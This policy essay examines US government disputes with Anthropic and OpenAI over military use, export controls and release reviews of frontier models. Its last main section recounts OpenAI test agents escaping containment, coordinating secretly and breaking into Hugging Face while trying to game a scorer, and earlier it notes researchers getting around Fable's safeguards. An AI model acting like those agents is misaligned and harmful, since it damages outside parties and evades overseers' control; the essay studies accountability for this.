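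Courts seldom grant such requests. But the full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to hear Anthropic's case. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

### Ending the contract

The Pentagon's simplest option was to stop buying from Anthropic. No court would have objected, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

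The designation put pressure on Anthropic mostly by frightening other companies, and much less through the loss of the Pentagon's own spending. Ending the contract alone would have cost Anthropic about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and that it would lose several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

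The government argued that an ordinary termination was not enough because Claude could still return inside a contractor's product, which is a real difficulty. Lin pointed to existing rules that generally stop contractors from giving a subcontract worth more than $45,000 to a company barred from federal work. But those rules exempt ordinary off-the-shelf products, and some uses of Claude might qualify for that exemption. The Pentagon could also have written narrower bans into particular contracts, such as those for software that controls weapons.

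### Compelling a developer to supply

Unlike a ban, using the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude in military use. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened to use the act but did not, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether it could override a developer's restrictions.

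Compulsion would work better for getting a developer's existing model than for getting a new one. The Pentagon already had a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off, so an order to ignore two clauses in the contract would have required little from the company's engineers. An order to train a new model that never refuses would have required Anthropic to make something it didn't sell. Its researchers could have resigned, and officials would have struggled to tell whether those who stayed were doing their best.

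Lin treated Hegseth's threat as evidence against the government because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. A supplier can be both essential and untrustworthy, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. But a government that really feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying the army.

### Switching suppliers and applying pressure in public

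The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, which showed that its threat to switch was credible. Switching punishes a developer less than a designation does, but makes the ministry less dependent. The government can also act outside procurement, as it did in June when it used export controls on two Anthropic models.

Officials can also damage a supplier with public statements. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained that it was perhaps "not the day to be on CNBC". Freedom Bunker reports that the shares were sold at $83, closed their first day at $97.17, and stood at about $87.63 before the market opened on November 20. They were already falling, so it is unclear how much harm Michael did.

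The designation did not cripple Anthropic, which went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. The D.C. majority had made a similar point in September, citing a valuation of over $900 billion. But Lin had blocked the wider bans in late March, leaving only the narrower § 4713 designation in force, so the company's growth is weak evidence of what the full set of bans would have done.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

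OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the agreement rules out nearly the same uses Anthropic refused, but The Intercept disputes this.

If OpenAI's contract allows anything the government considers lawful, the companies differ mainly in who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic's clause would have forbidden a large surveillance programme even if the Pentagon's lawyers had concluded that it was lawful. Under OpenAI's contract, the government's view of the law would prevail, and OpenAI could only object or try to end the agreement.

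Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater" and that some of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's statements about it were lies. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his company's place, and OpenAI had reasons to make the protections sound strong. The public cannot fully check either account because of the government's redactions.

Google's terms for classified work are less clear. The Pentagon announced its agreement with the company in May, four months after Hegseth's order on "any lawful use", so Google probably accepted some version of that phrase. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

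The comparison with OpenAI also raises doubts about the Pentagon's stated reason for the ban. If OpenAI's account of its cloud service is accurate, the company has more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had with a copy of its model on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests, which the D.C. majority would presumably call manipulation. If officials had mainly feared that a developer could make its model fail, they should have worried more about OpenAI's arrangement. They seem to have cared more about getting the contract term they wanted, or to have trusted OpenAI more.

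### What a developer can do in return

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the Pentagon found other suppliers, so one company's refusal mainly limits how its own model is used. If all the leading developers refused the same use, they would affect policy much more. Even a single refusal can contribute to a backlash against a company that agrees, as happened with OpenAI's deal.

Anthropic sued on March 9 and 17 days later won a temporary order from Lin against the broadest penalties. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the time the court ruled in September, the Pentagon had moved most of the work elsewhere.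 Even if Anthropic wins on rehearing, it can't force the Pentagon to return as a customer.

The lawsuits forced the government to produce its evidence. Without them, the public might not know that the Pentagon's official reasoning was only four pages long, or that the day after the designation, Michael thought a deal was close.

Publicity brought Anthropic unusually broad support. Former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs for the company in the Washington case. But Michael complained about Anthropic's public statements in his memo. Companies with less money for lawyers might keep their objections private, and the public would then hear less about what the military wants AI to do.

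Withdrawing service is the form of pressure the Pentagon feared most, but Anthropic had little ability to do this for copies of Claude already on military systems. The company could have refused to help with the transition, but that would have hurt the troops using Claude and made the Pentagon's warnings look justified. A cloud provider has more power to cut off service, but doing so during a war would probably deter ministries from ever relying on that company again.

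Anthropic got further by building something the government wanted. It announced Mythos on April 7, less than six weeks after Trump promised that the government would "not do business with them again". It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and it later committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. By April 17 Amodei was at the White House discussing ways to work together, and the NSA was soon using the model.

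## Who decides whether a frontier model may be released?

Congress has never given an agency the job of approving AI models before release. In practice, the decision has depended on what officials ask for and what a company thinks it would lose by refusing. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that disclaimed any licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide.

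### The executive order of June 2

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), bases its review of models only on their ability to break into computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models do well enough on a classified test to count as "covered frontier models". The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

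The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up the test and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. It can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

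An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out, although some news reports described it as a wait before public launch. The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait for the model after trusted partners get it, or define a trusted partner.

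Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department, which has only a consulting role in the order, soon used one of those powers.

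### How a rule about foreigners removed a model for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was for the public, while only a few trusted organisations got Mythos. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reasons, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

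Export controls can also apply inside the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. So Anthropic would have had to turn away a French student in Boston as well as a customer in Paris. It also had to cut off its own foreign employees.

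Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore cut off all users that evening.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted this result and used a rule about foreigners to get it. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. A ban on foreign users alone would not have achieved that, since Americans can hack government systems too. This doesn't prove what Lutnick intended, but anyone who knew how an online AI service works could have predicted the outcome.

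### Amazon's report

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Amazon has said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies testing the release also found a workaround.

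The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He gave one of the fullest public accounts of the government's reasons, but he had left his White House job in March.

Anthropic said the researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but other companies could check its claim because it named the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

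A group of security experts also asked the administration to reverse the directive. Their organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not far ahead of all others (*Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, 2026). He also blamed Anthropic for advertising it as if it were far ahead.

Lutnick gave no reasons for the directive, so people came up with their own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the directive as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged this view by celebrating the directive as proof that he was right to throw Anthropic out.

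Few other officials seem to have reviewed the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to.

### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

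Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in more than 99% of attempts but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments on security and cooperation as his reason for lifting the controls, according to a Reuters report carried by DW.

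Anthropic had already been doing some of this for nearly two years. Even so, the government obtained the company's commitments to cooperate after taking its main product off the market, and within a month of an order that described cooperation as voluntary.

### GPT-5.6's limited release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead it started with about 20 companies, because two White House offices had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stage the release, but it hadn't expected to need their approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

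OpenAI described the arrangement differently in public and in private. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company "shared" the participants' names with the government. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees officials were approving access "customer by customer", which sounds much more like a requirement to get the government's permission.

The company said that GPT-5.6 could find bugs in Chrome and Firefox but had not produced a complete working attack by itself in the company's tests. It also publicly objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The classified test and the framework were not due until August 1, so officials had held back both companies' models before finishing the process for judging them.

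### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Dean Ball, who wants private certifiers to do much of this work, reached a similar conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The administration calls its framework voluntary, and OpenAI also described its own limits as voluntary.

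A company can decline some of what officials ask. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for review and only Meta had not, according to a New York Times report cited in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*. The administration was pressing Meta to join, and Meta said it hoped to sign soon, but it could still negotiate without losing a product.

Refusing to hold back a particular model is much riskier. By the government's account, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after the company refused to hold the model back. Anthropic had let officials test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, as it noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so taking part in a voluntary review did not protect it. This is only one case, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration.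 But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it accepted limits two weeks later.

A company that disagrees with a decision has no appeal under the executive order, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Anthropic got the directive lifted by negotiating with the department that had issued it. This worked quickly, but a company with fewer customers or worse connections might have waited much longer.

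The rules are also not public. In early August, officials gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies an overview of the new framework, according to Axios reporting relayed by Techdirt. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, The Information reported. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organisations had early access by August, with no published rules on who qualifies.

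Congress was not much better informed in June. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the legal basis for the directive as lawmakers understood it from public accounts and conversations with experts.

It is therefore fair to call submitting a model for testing "voluntary", but misleading to describe its release that way. Conner's term is more accurate, though a normal licensing system would treat companies better, because applicants can usually find out what they have to do and can rely on a licence once they have it. Ball wrote in June that even the administration didn't seem to know which safety standards would satisfy it. OpenAI got approval for one model but learned little about what the next would need.

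Conner also worries that officials could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. Nobody has reported anything like this, but no published rule prevents it. He concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and that the government may sometimes need the power to restrict a model.

### Why the courts haven't settled it

Just Security argues that if Trump had made the review mandatory, courts would have quickly blocked it, because his order doesn't rely on any act of Congress. A voluntary review avoids that problem because a company that does what officials ask has no order to challenge.

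The directive to Anthropic did have a legal basis, but an uncertain one. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls it plausible and distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling:

- **The model's weights.** These fit the export rules best. But people who use Fable online never receive its weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled products, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. To ban all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters weren't good enough.
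- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have traditionally not applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to some remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't go that far.

If only the first reading is correct, Commerce had no power to cut off ordinary users. The Harvard Law Review also treats it as unsettled whether a model's reply counts as an export. Anthropic complied, and Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, so no judge had to decide the question.

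A lawsuit would have been a poor way to get Fable back. After suing in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic waited 17 days for a temporary order and more than five months for a ruling. Talks with Commerce took about as long as getting the temporary order had, and the company didn't have to accuse Lutnick of breaking the law while asking for his help.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that developers know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model against the government's wishes. The government has many ways to retaliate because developers also depend on it for contracts, export permissions and restraint in enforcing the law. A company that is fairly sure it would win a case over one model might still decide not to pursue it, because the government could retaliate in these other areas.

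Just Security is less sympathetic and says the leading companies may comply because they like the arrangement. They help design the framework and become "trusted partners", while smaller competitors are left out. Altman did welcome the executive order, but OpenAI complained publicly about the limits on GPT-5.6, which kept the model from most of its customers for nearly two weeks. The big developers probably like having a say in the review but dislike waiting for permission.

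Customers might have better reasons to sue. Banks, hospitals and universities that used Fable lost it without warning, and many of them have less to fear from the administration than Anthropic does. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to work out who outside the companies could bring such a case. He thinks the First Amendment could matter because people use these models to write. Until someone wins, officials can treat what happened in June as a precedent, and developers have no judgment to cite against them.

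### What would a law change?

Congress could replace these informal requests with a review that has published rules. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law includes one, which Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, assessed clause by clause. In the version she examined, OpenAI proposes that developers submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. It would work as follows:

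| | Practice since June 2026 | OpenAI's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | The most capable, above a threshold not yet set |
| Must developers take part? | No, on paper | Yes |
| How long does it take? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to a deadline set by law |
| What if testers run out of time? | No published rule | The developer may release the model |
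| Can the government stop a release? | Not under the order, but Commerce did so with export controls | CAISI couldn't |
| What does the public learn? | The order requires no disclosure | The findings and how the developer responded |

Khan doubts this would restrain developers much. CAISI could recommend changes, but a developer could publish the recommendations and release the model anyway. The developer would still be liable for severe harm, but holding it liable afterward would not reverse a catastrophe.

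She also thinks a model shouldn't be cleared for release just because the testing deadline has passed. If CAISI can test two models at a time and four developers submit models in the same month, two models would be released untested because the testers were busy. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. De Mooy agrees with OpenAI that a developer should be free to release its model when time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons.

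The choice depends on which failure seems worse. An extension protects the public when testers are overworked, but a government could punish a developer by keeping testers overworked to delay a release. A month's delay would also use up a good part of a lead that usually lasts only a few months. Allowing a single extension of fixed length, and funding CAISI well enough to make extensions rare, would largely solve both problems. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects how far that money goes to depend more on experts' salaries than on computing costs.

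Anthropic has proposed a stronger system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Amodei published the proposal in June, days before Lutnick's letter arrived, and wanted protection against political favouritism in return. Anthropic's October bill would make it much harder for officials to intervene, because they would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The company's experience that summer may explain the difference.

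Any of these laws would need tests that people accept, and some of those tests don't exist. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape human control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out such methods with the developers. Companies would then help write the tests that their own models have to pass, which could easily lead to regulatory capture. Agreeing on definitions also takes time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covers.

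Cyber abilities are easier to test, so a law could start with them. De Mooy notes that export rules have long listed the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger a review, while officials have kept their methods secret. Congress could likewise require a public description of the abilities that make a model "covered", so that developers would know roughly when to expect a review. It could also require written reasons for each decision and allow appeals to a different authority.

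None of this would prevent another letter like Lutnick's if Congress left Commerce's export powers as they are. The department could still restrict a model days after it had passed every test. Conner therefore wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model, whichever law they use.

According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would create an emergency power to shut models down and put a new Commerce under secretary in charge of enforcement instead of CAISI. It would also permanently override state laws, so states couldn't step in if the under secretary chose not to enforce the federal rules.

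## Who is responsible when a company runs the model and others oversee it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Even a strict review before release would probably have missed this, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Officials were reviewing the company's products that summer, but nobody outside OpenAI was in a position to stop the test.

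People who ask who was responsible for an accident like this may be asking any of four questions:

- Who caused the harm?
- Who had a duty to prevent it?
- Who has to pay for it?
- Who has to explain it to the public and face the consequences?

Different parties can be responsible in different ways. If a city bus crashes because a mechanic fitted its brakes badly, the mechanic caused the crash, the bus company had a duty to inspect the work, an insurer pays the injured passengers, and the mayor is accountable to voters.

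### Many hands and the power to stop

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called part of this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely. On this view, not knowing is a poor excuse for someone who should have expected the kind of mistake that was made. He rejected two common alternatives. One is to blame whoever is in charge, who may have known nothing about the decision. The other is to blame the whole organisation, which treats an official who ignored a warning the same as one who never saw it.

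An overseer's responsibility also depends on its powers. Anthropic alone decided to restrict access to Mythos in April 2026. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have blocked a wider release. California and New York require developers to disclose information about their models but don't let regulators halt them. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone and criminals had used it, Californian officials would have been to blame only if they had failed to read the disclosures or pass on a warning. Legislators would have had to explain why those officials lacked the power to do more.

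An overseer that can stop the operator shares the duty to prevent harm. The Commerce Department took on some of that duty in June, when it showed it could force a model off the market. If officials now leave a model on sale after learning it is dangerous, they can't say the choice was entirely the company's.

A drawback of this power is that a developer can defend itself by pointing out that the government approved its model. That approval should not excuse a developer that knew about a fault the testers missed. The developer and the testers can both be fully to blame, because one's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

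### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. To see the models' full abilities, the company ran the test without the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The models exploited flaws in other companies' software to reach the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

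OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check the agents anticipated, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

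*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys to its working systems.

OpenAI's technical report lists several occasions on which its staff noticed something wrong:

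| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security alert led on-call staff to ExploitGym agents, which were using the message board | They advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of a shared software service | The company took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
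| July 19 | Another alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

### Who could have prevented it?

OpenAI set the agents a task of 898 problems. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also let the agents reason for an unusually long time. Many agents therefore had a problem that might be impossible and plenty of time to look for a way to cheat.

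The company has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those instructions would help in judging its staff's conduct. An instruction to stay inside the test environment would show that somebody had thought about the risk, though the agents might have ignored it.

OpenAI also built the containment, using software from another company, JFrog, that had flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left passwords exposed on the internet. JFrog, Hugging Face and these users all contributed to the accident, but only OpenAI chose to run thousands of hacking agents with the safeguards off, so it had by far the strongest duty to prevent the harm.

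A May paper on ExploitGym by researchers from several universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is some evidence that OpenAI's staff could have foreseen the attack. According to seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper reported that GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 of the hidden codes, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through a flaw it was not supposed to use. This showed that models would take unapproved routes to an answer, though not that they would attack another company. The events of late May and early July are stronger evidence, because by then agents had already reached the internet and taken over one of OpenAI's own services.

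Several people could have stopped the test, but they knew different things. The on-call staff on June 27 knew about the message board and advised against stopping. The leaders who responded on July 5 could have kept the test closed for longer, but OpenAI says they did not realise that agents were communicating with each other. Thompson's problem therefore arises here within a single company. His approach would also hold leaders responsible for how they organised the work, since they decide which alerts reach them.

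Blaming the agents would leave OpenAI's managers with nothing to explain, and an agent can't compensate anyone or appear before Congress. This is true even though one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and others joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task.

### Who has paid?

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not agreed to either by July 27, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. The $100 million equals about 18 hours of OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said his company lacks the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on Politico's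 reporting.

On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court to hold it liable, arguing that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group, which was not itself a victim, wants an order forbidding OpenAI to let its technology enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

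California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of misleading the public about its safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

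Bonta is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation by both of the OpenAI entities he named, the penalty would be $3.5 million, which is less than OpenAI spends on computing in 40 minutes. The money would go to public funds instead of Hugging Face. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the penalty.

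OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This objection has some merit. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. But OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Although not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders, OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised after so many warnings.

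### Is it a crime?

A person who did what the agents did would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks in without anyone telling it to, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026). They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to turn off a hacking model's safeguards and leave the model a route to the internet.

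Proving recklessness may not be enough for a conviction. The relevant provision punishes someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without permission and then recklessly damages it, so a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the entry.

The security expert Bruce Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a program that the graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. It spread much further than he expected, and a court upheld his conviction. The main difference is that Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, inadequately, to contain its agents. The comparison would be closer if evidence showed that managers knew the agents were attacking outsiders and let them continue.

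Britain may have a similar gap. Its computer misuse law dates from 1990, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each decision to reduce safeguards and why, because such records can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The records would also help investigators work out who knew what, so regulators might want to require them.

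### Who has answered to the public?

OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it and published a 37-page report in August. It also gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and the two groups wrote a 91-page report. Most companies would reveal less after a security failure.

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. It said its report notes any redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions.

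The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for fixing the problem. They could explain in detail why agents joined the attack, but not why staff let the test continue after June 27. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account for that, unless the lawsuits produce more evidence.

METR also admitted that, while writing, it worried that harsh treatment might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in again. This concern affected some of its judgment calls, though it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry. METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of serious incidents, with investigators given access to training data and the models, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

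### The White House accord

The accord that Trump signed with six companies on September 29 fits on a single page. Its main principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into other systems.
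2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' and internal team's reports.

The accord assigns the duty to prevent harm but leaves open who pays if the company fails. It has no formal means of enforcement, and the signatories agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

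The journalist David Sanger reported that the new pledge closely resembles the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained in 2023 (Sanger, 2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told him that officials knew even then that promises would not be enough. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that companies accepting responsibility now was far better than waiting years for an international agreement. A treaty would take longer, but Congress could pass a law without one.

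Some of the four checks probably would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI already had monitoring, and it raised alarms on June 27 and July 5. The bigger problem was that people who saw the signs did not get the right information to people who could stop the test. A good internal team might have fixed that. An annual auditor probably would not have noticed in time, and neither would a board committee that waited for the auditor's report.

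### The task force on liability

The White House task force studying liability is called the "Super Intelligence Force". Trump announced it on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report, so its report is due at the start of February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

Clayton said of AI systems that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He wants companies to help the affected organisations, and the group is considering mandatory incident reporting.

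A general duty to report would help the government learn about accidents that victims haven't noticed. It would not determine who pays, and neither can Clayton, because judges and legislators decide what a company owes its victims. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the effort lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

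The group's membership may also limit what it looks at. Emil Michael, who buys AI for the Pentagon and led its fight with Anthropic, is one of three vice chairs. He has good reason to want developers held responsible for faulty products, but less reason to ask when the Pentagon should be held responsible for its own mistakes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Sanger reports that companies signing the accord also committed to including outside experts who can blow the whistle in their development process. The two developers that have announced such arrangements give their evaluators different rights.

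Anthropic described its arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff members get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

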